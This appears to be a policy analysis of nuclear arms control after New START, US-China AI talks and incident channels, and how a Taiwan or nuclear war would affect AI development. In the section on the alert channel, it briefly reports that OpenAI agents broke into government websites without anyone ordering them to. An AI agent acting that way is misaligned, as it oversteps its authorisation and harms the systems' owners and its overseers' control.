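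The agreement rules out a machine that decides by itself to launch nuclear weapons. That is useful, but according to AI Frontiers, it was easy to agree on because neither leader would have considered such a machine. The statement is not binding and includes no inspections. Because such pledges are hard to verify, Lin recommends that each country also set its own limits.

Schwartz and Horowitz's *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) examines whether automation makes nuclear threats more credible. If so, a government might break the pledge to gain that advantage. But it would have to tell its rivals about its automated system, which would openly contradict its promise of human control.

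The Biden-Xi statement does not mention the information a leader uses to decide. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in sensors, intelligence and conventional weapons could create false confidence even if a person makes the final choice. American policy since 2022 has been broader, requiring a person "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. Dumbacher wants all nuclear powers to similarly keep people in control of early warning.

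Putting this into practice is difficult. Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and control (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). Nuclear and conventional decisions are also becoming harder to separate. The false report about the Chinese ship could have started a crisis between two nuclear powers, but rules for nuclear command would not have applied to it.

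A human in the loop would not have been enough either, since an analyst wrote the question and sent out the answer, commanders ordered the preparations, and people were going to carry out the boarding. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* presents the agreement between the United States and China as only a starting point, and the ship incident suggests a possible next step. Armed forces could require every intelligence report to identify which claims came from AI, and require someone to check those claims against the original sources before anyone uses force. This rule would not need a treaty, and it would have stopped the boarding before the aircraft took off.

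## From the end of New START to the Shenzhen summits

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Later that year the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and in November the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met in Shenzhen. By early December they had agreed to hold more talks and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit nuclear weapons or AI development.

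### What New START limited

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010, and it took effect in February 2011. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. It did not cover stored warheads or shorter-range weapons. It also counted each bomber as a single warhead, which is one reason independent estimates of deployed warheads exceed 1,550.

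The two governments exchanged data twice a year on the number and location of their weapons, and notified each other when they moved a missile. Each side could also carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At these bases, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile, and the hosts opened it so the inspectors could count the warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

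Suppose Russia had secretly put two extra warheads on 40 of its 400 missiles. An inspection of one missile chosen at random would have had a 10% chance of finding the violation. The chance would have risen to 65% after ten inspections and 88% after twenty, which would have taken two years. During that time Russia would have gained 80 warheads, about 5% of the limit and far too few to stop the United States from retaliating. The inspections could be slow and imperfect because a violation that went undetected for a year or two would have made little difference.

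### How verification lapsed

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped sharing data, and the United States then withheld its own. In the last full exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States 1,420.

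When the treaty expired, neither side had inspected the other's missiles for almost six years. Each could still count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but could not see how many warheads each missile carried.

New START allowed only one extension, which Biden and Putin had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year while the two sides negotiated. The Arms Control Association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) says Trump did not respond, while its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) says he turned the offer down. The limits ended in February 2026, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

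The expiry of New START probably reduced what each government knew about the other less than the 2023 suspension already had. But it ended the limit on deployed warheads that both had promised to respect. Each can now put more warheads on its existing missiles, which is much quicker than building new missiles.

### Why China refuses limits

China has rejected three-way negotiations since Trump first proposed them in 2019. The White House reported that Trump argued for such negotiations when Xi visited Washington in September 2026, but the Arms Control Association points out that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention them.

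The size of China's arsenal explains much of its refusal. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits because it has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. If all three countries adopted New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads, China could increase its deployed force more than fortyfold, and the United States would face two rivals with a combined 3,100. If they froze their forces at present levels, China would stay far behind while the agreement lasted.

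Inspections would also reveal the location of every launcher, which is riskier for China, with 600 warheads, than for a country with 4,000.

China has instead proposed that the nuclear powers promise one another never to use nuclear weapons first. China already has this policy, so it would give up nothing. The United States keeps the option of first use to protect its allies, and Russia relies on that option openly. Inspectors could not verify such a promise either, because it concerns what leaders would do in a war. So far, each government has preferred the agreement that would require it to give up the least.

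Russia has long said that wider negotiations should include Britain and France, which have several hundred warheads between them. This request is reasonable, since Russia might fight all three Western nuclear powers at once. But the American condition would add one country to the talks and the Russian condition would add two, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

Lower-level contacts have gone a little further. American and Chinese officials briefly resumed nuclear talks in November 2023, but Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported the following year that the talks had stalled. In 2026 the State Department said that mid-level officials were again quietly discussing Chinese force levels and nuclear testing, alongside regular meetings of the five long-established nuclear powers. Testing is contentious because the United States accuses China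 of conducting a banned test in 2020 and Trump has threatened to resume American tests "on an equal basis".

### The three-way meeting in Shenzhen

Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump said the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss cutting nuclear weapons. According to *Trump, Xi, Putin conclude historic meeting on Ukraine war, nuclear arm* (2026), Xi told the others that nuclear weapons should be "prohibited" and "eliminated", as he had said before while China was expanding its arsenal.

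They issued a declaration with four points, which Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints in full. Three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, and the powers of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The declaration gives no starting date or numbers and does not mention AI.

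Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, calls this "useful but woefully insufficient". The same three countries, with Britain and France, made the same statement about nuclear war in 2022 and added the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The five have also held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, but it has not produced tangible results on arms control.

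The main change may be in China's position. After seven years of refusing three-way negotiations, Xi signed a promise of three-way talks. But he may not have conceded much, because talks on "reducing nuclear risks" could cover hotlines and advance notice of missile tests without covering the size of China's arsenal.

Kimball wants all five countries to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. A freeze would be simpler to negotiate than cuts, and satellites could check part of it, though not the warheads inside missiles. But China would have to accept its inferior position. A freeze therefore looks more realistic as a first agreement between the United States and Russia, whose forces are roughly equal.

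### The dialogue on "superintelligence"

Before Trump returned to office, American and Chinese officials had held one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, said the Chinese were mainly interested in catching up with the United States, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). He does not expect China to negotiate about safety in good faith.

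Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought the first session might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

At their September summit in Washington, the two leaders set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a separate channel for reporting incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as promising another exchange by November. The talks are about AI in general, despite the name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

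The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

Before and after the summit, Trump ruled out limits on development. On the morning of the talks he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Two days later he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He claimed that it led by at least a year and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", as CBS News' *Trump and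 Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports.

By contrast, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, had said in May that the country could discuss AI with China "because we are in the lead".

### What November added

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him warning against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

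Trump and Xi met separately in Shenzhen on the day of the three-way meeting. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives only Bessent's description of the agreement. The Chinese state news agency's more general account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to cooperate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

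Even Bessent's account of the agreement leaves unclear what makes an operation "major" and how much a person must do to be involved. An officer who approves a computer-generated list of targets might count as involved.

Trump was as reluctant to regulate AI in Shenzhen as he had been in Washington. In a speech to the APEC meeting, he said that AI had some negative aspects and needed great care, but that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He also told NBC that he and Xi had agreed in China that minimal guardrails were a good thing. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

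It is not clear whether officials held a separate session of the dialogue in November or whether the leaders' meeting was the promised exchange. Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Officials have said that meeting will cover trade, including tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and a trade truce that expires in January. They have not announced a further agreement on AI. The Straits Times' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their relationship. AI could become part of that plan.

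Russia is not part of the AI dialogue or the incident channel, and Bessent described the agreement on military AI as one between Trump and Xi. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* suggests that talks between Washington and Beijing on AI and nuclear security distance China from Russia, and that this is one reason the 2024 statement took more than a year to negotiate. Leaving Russia out makes it easier to agree on frontier AI, since Russia has few frontier systems to limit. The omission is more serious for military AI, because Russia could automate parts of its nuclear forces without a frontier model.

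### What the alert channel could do

An alert channel is most useful for stopping one government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal and several American government websites without anyone ordering them to. If an American company's agent got into a Chinese military network, Washington could use the channel to explain what had happened.

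China would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten such intrusions is deliberate. If every government always claims that an intrusion was an accident, China learns nothing from the claim, and the chance of a deliberate attack is still 10%. If the United States also hands over the agent's records, and a government hiding a real attack could produce convincing false ones only a fifth of the time, convincing records would lower the chance to about 2%.

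The channel is therefore much more useful if the two sides agree in advance what evidence they will share. That would be hard for the Americans, because an agent's records could reveal how an advanced model works and Trump does not want to "open it up". Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies says a hotline's value also depends on who staffs it and how much priority each government gives it, according to the Los Angeles Times.

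### What a negotiator has to work with

Even if both governments wanted to limit AI, they would find it harder to write and enforce a treaty than the Americans and Russians did with New START.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Things to count | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Advanced chips and large data centres, but not capability itself |
| Ways to inspect | Satellites, exchanged data and visits to bases | Mostly proposals that no treaty has tried |
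| Who owns it | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| Gain from cheating | Small when both sides have large arsenals | Possibly decisive |

Chips are the most promising thing to count, because few companies can make the best ones and frontier training needs many of them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the snapshots matched training runs the developer had declared. If a forbidden run used 1% of a country's chips, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one chip used in that run.

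This would work only if inspectors knew about nearly all the chips. A secret stock of smuggled or domestically made chips would never be in the sample. The limit would also weaken with time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, then after two years a training run at the legal limit could achieve what would once have taken nine times as much. A limit of 1,550 warheads doesn't weaken like this, although missiles do become more accurate.

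Private ownership makes limits on AI slower to put in place, because an American president who promised them would need a law or the companies' consent. Models that companies release for anyone to download are another problem, since no government can take back copies already on computers abroad. Brookings lists these open models among the issues the dialogue still has to address.

The most important consideration is how much a country could gain by cheating on an AI treaty. Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of a few months could be decisive, in which case inspectors would not have the years to detect cheating that they had under New START. If he is wrong, a treaty could work with inspections almost as imperfect as New START's. Whether an AI treaty is practical therefore depends partly on the same disputed claim that makes people want to race to superintelligence.

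### Whether the talks manage the race

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation can exist alongside competition and does not require trust. Asialink takes the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as evidence that China and the United States can manage risks while competing hard for leadership. Analysts quoted by CBS News valued the September summit for setting up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

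The Cold War partly supports this view. The 1963 hotline came nine years before the first limits on missiles, so talks that begin with communication can later produce restraint. But nine years from 2026 is 2035, and many AI developers expect AGI before then. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to those limits when each was confident it could retaliate, whereas Trump thinks he is winning the AI race and sees a limit as a way for others to stop him.

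Neither side has slowed down so far. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Without a breakthrough in arms control, Kimball expects "an unprecedented three-way buildup" of nuclear forces. The United States, Russia and China are also pursuing new nuclear weapons that they could use in a regional war.

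The sceptics are right about the build-ups, but the talks could still make war less likely. The incident channel and the military memorandum are meant to prevent misunderstandings that could start a war nobody wanted, and they can help even if nobody reduces an arsenal. The talks do almost nothing to delay superintelligence. Exchanging test methods might make a dangerous system less likely to be released, but the company that built it could fix the fault and carry on.

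Chips may be the only thing the United States could offer in return for Chinese limits on AI. McGuire thinks China mainly wants access to chips from the talks. But more chips would help Chinese companies advance, so before selling them, the United States would have to be confident that it could verify the limits.

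## What a Taiwan war or a nuclear war would do to AI development

A war over Taiwan would probably delay superintelligence more than anything Trump, Xi and Putin have agreed to, because the island makes most of the chips that frontier AI needs. A nuclear war could delay it for decades or hardly at all, depending on how many weapons the two sides used and where. But war also gives governments a reason to spend more on AI and take less care, so it could speed up any work that survived.

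The delays in this table are informed guesses and do not come from a model. They assume that AI would otherwise keep improving at about its present pace.

| War | Likely effect on the race | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional war that stops Taiwan's chip production | Slows everyone, and may leave the United States further ahead | Six months to three years |
| A limited use of nuclear weapons | Depends mainly on how governments react and whether East Asia keeps making chips | Almost none to several years |
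| A large exchange between two great powers | Ends the present race, though another country might take it up | One to several decades |

### How much of the supply is in Taiwan

Companies such as Nvidia design AI chips but pay the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC earned 69.9% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026).

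Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chips range from about 60% to over 90%, largely because they count different things. Bloomberg Economics (2026) uses 62% for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that do a computer's calculations, based on factory capacity in 2024. The Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* gives 92% for logic chips of 10 nanometres and smaller. Chipmakers name each generation after a length in nanometres, and smaller numbers mean newer technology. Van Gerven's *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* gives 68% of capacity for chips of 16 nanometres and smaller, but 80% for chips that require the most advanced lithography machines.

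The higher figures are more relevant to AI. The German broadcaster DW reports that TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced chips used in AI, and few other factories could take over Nvidia's orders at short notice.

TSMC is building plants abroad. On 4 December 2026 President Trump attended a ceremony for the fifth phase of its site in Phoenix, Arizona. The company plans ten chip plants, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre there, at a total cost of $265 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Most of these have not been built yet. The dates below come from that report, The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026), Evertiq's *TSMC targets 3nm production at second Japan fab by 2028* (2026) and Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026).

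| TSMC plant | Chip generation | Mass production |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first plant | 4 nanometres | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona, second plant | 3 nanometres | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Japan, second plant | 3 nanometres | 2028 |
| Arizona, third plant | 2 nanometres and below | By the end of the decade |

TSMC started making 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2025, so Arizona may be about four years behind. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026) reports that about 30% of TSMC's capacity for chips of 2 nanometres and below could be in the United States by 2030. Most of the rest would presumably still be in Taiwan. The Stimson Center expects the United States to need decades to match Taiwan's concentration of suppliers and skilled workers.

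A finished chip also needs advanced packaging, which joins it to fast memory, before it can be used as an AI processor. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, note that even chips made in Arizona would have to go back to Taiwan for steps like this until the American site could do them itself. Most of the memory comes from South Korea, which a war in the region would also cut off from much of its trade. The Arizona plants would therefore be of limited use in a war that began in 2027.

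### A conventional war over Taiwan

Bloomberg Economics describes a war that opens with Chinese missile strikes and cyberattacks on Taiwan, and perhaps on American bases nearby. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to important industrial sites, so even accurate missiles could damage the chip plants. China might cut undersea cables and electricity, and engineers may not want to work under fire.

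A blockade alone could stop Taiwan's chip production, because the island imports nearly all its energy and its chip plants need a steady supply of electricity, chemicals and spare parts.

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost the world $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of global output. That is more than the 2008 financial crisis or the Covid pandemic cost. Output would fall by 6.6% in the United States, 11% in China and 23% in South Korea. The estimate assumes that neither country attacks the other's homeland and that nobody uses nuclear weapons. The Stimson Center cites an estimate of about $1.6 trillion from the research firm Rhodium Group, but this covers only what a year-long blockade would cost industries that use Taiwan's chips.

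AI development would continue if a war cut off the supply of new chips, because companies would still have the ones they had already installed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world's AI computing power is 100 units and doubles every year. Without a war, it would reach 400 units after two years. If a war cut new supply to 20 units a year, it would reach only 140 in that time. If annual doubling then resumed, computing power would reach 400 units about 18 months later than it would have without the war.

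The delay is shorter if researchers keep finding ways to do more with each chip. If better methods triple what a chip can achieve every year, AI would by this measure become 36 times more capable over the two years without a war and 12.6 times more capable with one, a delay of only about seven months. But researchers need chips to test new methods, and governments might move some researchers to military work, so the delay would probably be between seven months and the earlier, longer estimate.

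The effect of a Taiwan war on AI development depends largely on how long chip production is interrupted. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post whose author calls most of it speculation, cites two estimates. One is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The other is that the world's production of processors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. In that case, most of today's AI chips would wear out before anyone could replace them, and AI development might go backwards.

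The survival of Taiwan's engineers would make a large difference to how quickly other countries could rebuild chip production. TSMC has cut the time it takes to build a plant abroad from about six quarters to four or five, according to Hartware, and much of that skill belongs to people who work in Taiwan. *Evaluating Taiwan's Tactics* examines ways Taiwan could keep its chip industry out of Chinese hands, including destroying the plants, sabotaging them and evacuating key staff by sea. Evacuation would help other countries rebuild, while destroying the plants would only stop China from using them. China might gain little from capturing the plants anyway, since it would need the cooperation of their workers and of foreign suppliers to run them.

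AI companies would also find it harder to raise money. TSMC's ten largest customers have a combined market value of about $14 trillion, largely because investors expect AI to be very profitable. Bloomberg Economics warns that a market crash and a slump in investment could make the damage worse than its model's estimate. AI companies that depend on new funding might fail, while Google or Microsoft could rely on profits from their other businesses.

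The American government might then pay for chip plants, or give them first claim on scarce equipment, as the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission suggested in 2024. But missiles, ships and drones need chips too, and a government at war usually prefers weapons it can use within months. The Second World War sped up the American atomic bomb programme and held back the German one.

### Who would be ahead afterwards

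The United States would enter the war with far more AI computing power than China. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it could identify was in the United States, and about 15% was in China. American data centres would also keep their electricity unless the war spread to the US mainland. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country's power will depend partly on how many AI chips it has, because with more chips it can run more AI systems and get more work done. If nobody could buy new chips, America's lead in existing chips would matter more.

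China also relies on Taiwan for many of its best chips, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling it Nvidia chips. But China's own factories would probably keep running, because stopping them would require bombing the mainland of a nuclear power. Their chips are less advanced, but any steady supply would help China catch up if the United States had none. If the United States had 75 units of computing power and added nothing, while China had 15 and added ten a year, China would catch up in six years. Even small-scale chip production in Arizona would delay that.

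A war might also end in a deal that helped China. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that China could use a blockade, or the capture of a few outlying islands, to bargain for looser chip controls or access to Western chipmaking technology. American leaders who did not expect superintelligence soon might consider this a small concession to end a war. China's AI development would then speed up, and the race would become closer.

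If leaders came to believe in AGI during the fighting, they could attack each other's data centres and start secret AGI programmes with little room for safety research. The attacks could delay AGI, but the secret programmes would make it more dangerous if it arrived.

### A limited use of nuclear weapons

A war between the United States and China would carry a significant risk of nuclear escalation, according to Bloomberg Economics. The losing side might use one or two warheads against ships or a military base, hoping to frighten the other into a ceasefire.

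The explosions would probably do little direct damage to the AI industry, whose largest sites are far from the western Pacific. The United States has a huge cluster of data centres in northern Virginia and newer AI sites in places such as Memphis, Tennessee, and Abilene, Texas. The indirect effects could be larger. Shipping companies might refuse to enter East Asian waters, investors would sell, and some staff would leave San Francisco and other likely targets. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) warns that trade, finance and communication networks could spread the shock from a local nuclear event around the world.

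A nuclear explosion in space could disrupt AI development more than one on a military base. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. It put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and disabled several satellites. A similar explosion over North America might damage the electricity grid. Most data centres have generators but store only enough fuel for a few days, and manufacturers can take two to four years to deliver a large transformer. Estimates of the damage vary widely, so the effect on AI development could be anything from a short blackout to a delay of several years.

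A regional nuclear war could disrupt AI development even if neither of the leading AI powers took part. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill over two billion people worldwide, mostly through famine. In their smallest scenario, with 100 weapons about the size of the Hiroshima bomb, about 255 million people would go without food. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all import much of their food. If exporting countries kept their harvests at home, feeding people would be more urgent for these three than making AI chips. Scientists disagree about how much such a war would cool the climate, so it is uncertain whether it would disrupt AI development in this way.

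The political reaction could matter more than the damage. Governments might accept strict inspections after seeing what a few warheads had done, or they might arm faster. There is some precedent for each. The Cuban missile crisis led to arms control, while Hiroshima made Stalin hurry to build his own bomb.

If a nuclear threat or attack seemed to have won a war, other governments would want more weapons, along with AI that could find launchers and shoot down missiles. If both sides seemed to have suffered for nothing, their leaders would have a stronger case for limits. A war that began with an AI system's mistake would probably do the most to bring about limits on AI. After a war that escalated without such a mistake, governments might restrict nuclear weapons but not AI, or even rely on AI more to make up for the warheads they had given up.

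Limited nuclear use seems more likely to increase spending on military AI than to stop it. The extra spending may well not bring superintelligence closer, since armies would mostly want better warning, targeting and missile defence. AI safety would probably suffer either way, because few officials would delay a promising system for months of testing just after a nuclear attack.

### A large exchange between two great powers

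The National Academies committee proposes four standard scenarios for researchers to study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest represents a war between major nuclear powers. If that war were between the United States and Russia, it would probably destroy much of the American electricity grid and many of the cities where AI researchers live. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, and northern Virginia's data centres are next to Washington. Some remote sites might survive, but they would need power, spare parts and staff.

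The models would be the easiest part to save. A model's parameters are the numbers it adjusts as it learns. A trillion of them, at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes and fit on one hard drive. Many copies of open models are already on computers around the world. A single server with several advanced chips can run a trillion-parameter model, whereas training a better one takes tens of thousands of chips. Survivors could therefore use pre-war AI for years, perhaps for advice on farming, medicine and repairs, but they couldn't improve it much.

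China would then be the obvious country to continue the race. It has skilled researchers, data centres and chip factories of its own, and the United States could no longer protect Taiwan from it. But China's economy depends on trade with countries that would no longer be able to buy or sell much. It could also face famine, a danger scientists have debated since the 1980s.

According to the theory of nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the Earth. *Extinction of the human species* summarises the disagreement over how severe the effects would be. Xia and colleagues estimate that over five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, while Reisner and colleagues, in work from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, expect less soot and milder effects.

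The main question is how high the soot would rise. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years, while rain and other processes remove it fairly quickly from the lower atmosphere. Only very intense fires would lift large amounts of soot that high. Whether such fires would occur depends on how modern cities burn after an explosion has turned many of the buildings to rubble, and nobody has good data on that.

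The number of warheads also matters. The largest war that Xia and colleagues studied involved about 4,400 warheads and 150 million tonnes of soot. That is more than twice as many warheads as in the National Academies' largest scenario, and more than the United States and Russia now have deployed. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* also uses 150 million tonnes, but treats it as only one of many possible outcomes.

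Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at American nuclear weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an interest in the answer, since severe cooling would make even a successful first strike disastrous for the attacker. He may be right, but where scientists work is not evidence of how high smoke rises. The National Academies committee did no modelling of its own and concluded that the uncertainties were too great to predict the effects of any particular war. A United Nations panel should report in 2027.

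Whether a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would stop the AI race or shift it to other countries depends largely on how severe the cooling would be. If those who doubt severe cooling are right, China might feed itself and become the leading AI power by default, after a delay of perhaps ten years. With severe cooling, Chinese harvests would fail too, and few governments would be able to spare electricity and engineers for frontier AI.

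Even the mild case would leave China short of chipmaking machines. Their supplier ASML is in the Netherlands, a NATO country that Russia would have reason to attack. TSMC could run its existing machines only until it ran out of spare parts. China has been trying to develop its own machines, but a collapse in world trade would slow this down.

A large nuclear exchange between the United States and China would set the race back more, because it would hit both leading countries at once. Britain, France, Japan and the Gulf states have some AI researchers or large data centres, but none of them can make advanced AI chips without foreign suppliers.

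After 1945, West Germany and Japan took roughly five to ten years to regain their pre-war output, with help from an undamaged United States. Survivors of a large nuclear war might have no such help, and advanced chips need a longer chain of specialised suppliers than almost any other product. A delay of several decades in AI development therefore seems plausible, though this is conjecture.

The delay would probably be temporary. *Extinction of the human species* considers it unlikely that a nuclear war would directly cause human extinction. Survivors would still have books, old models and the knowledge that powerful AI was possible. They might want AI to replace workers who had died or to defend themselves against neighbours, or they might refuse to build another technology that could destroy them. Besides causing a terrible loss of life, a large war would give them more time to make this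 choice but leave them with weaker governments to enforce it.

### How an AI lead could make a Taiwan crisis more dangerous

Competition over AI could also help cause a war over Taiwan. Analysts used to say that Taiwan had a "silicon shield", because China would hesitate to attack an island whose chips it needed. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls have weakened this shield. The less access China has to Taiwan's best chips, the less it would lose if the factories stopped, while the United States would lose the main source of its lead in AI.

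They do not think AI would be the main reason for an attack. China's Communist Party has promised to unite Taiwan with the mainland for political reasons, and would want to do so even without AI. But if Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage in AI, an attack could seem like a way to prevent that as well as to take Taiwan.

The new chip plants in Arizona could affect the timing of a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will be meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. A war would slow American AI considerably until the country reaches that independence, and less afterwards, so a Chinese government that wanted to hold back its rival would have a reason to act early. Xi has also ordered his armed forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027, although this does not mean he has decided to invade.

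There are good reasons to doubt that China would attack Taiwan to slow American AI development. Its economy is weak, its forces have little combat experience, and its leaders may think that talk of AGI is exaggerated. An attack would also be a poor way to stop an American breakthrough that was only months away, because the United States would keep its existing chips, models and researchers. Cutting off the supply of chips works better against a rival that is still years from a breakthrough, but then the danger is less urgent and China could use the time to build its own chip industry.

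An American lead could also influence Washington. If the president believed that control of superintelligence depended on Taiwan, the United States would be more likely to fight for the island. That might deter China, but it would also make any war harder to limit. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making more chips in the United States to avoid this dependence. But the United States might care less about defending Taiwan if it had its own supply, and Trump has already questioned whether it should defend the island. Moving production to Arizona could therefore reduce China's incentive to attack Taiwan for its chips, but also raise its hopes of taking the island without an American response.

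Selling chips to China would restore part of the silicon shield, because Chinese companies that could buy TSMC's best products would have more to lose from a war. But the same chips would help those companies catch up in AI. The American government may therefore face a tradeoff between a larger lead in AI and a lower risk of war over Taiwan.

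## Forecasts of nuclear war and of superintelligence

Most forecasters think that, over the next few decades, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is much more likely than a nuclear war that kills millions. Combining the median expert forecasts from two surveys gives about a 10% chance that nuclear war comes first. These forecasts don't show whether nuclear war or an AI catastrophe is more likely, because AGI might do no great harm and is a lower bar than superintelligence.

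### The case for each answer

A nuclear war could start today, because the weapons already exist. More than 2,000 warheads are on high alert, and warning systems have produced false alarms. The Nobel Prize-winning physicist David Gross says that nearly all major disarmament agreements of the past 50 years have ended or lapsed (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, 2026). Nobody has built a superintelligence, and present methods may never produce one. Biddle objects that accounts of how a language model would end humanity remain vague, while how nuclear weapons would kill people is clear enough.

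No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Jagannathan (2026), in *Why AI should worry us more than nukes*, points out that even Israel, which reportedly has an undeclared arsenal and worries intensely about its survival, has not used one to protect itself. A year of peace does not make nuclear war more likely the next year. AI research, however, leaves developers with better systems and more computers each year, so AGI could arrive without anyone making a terrible decision.

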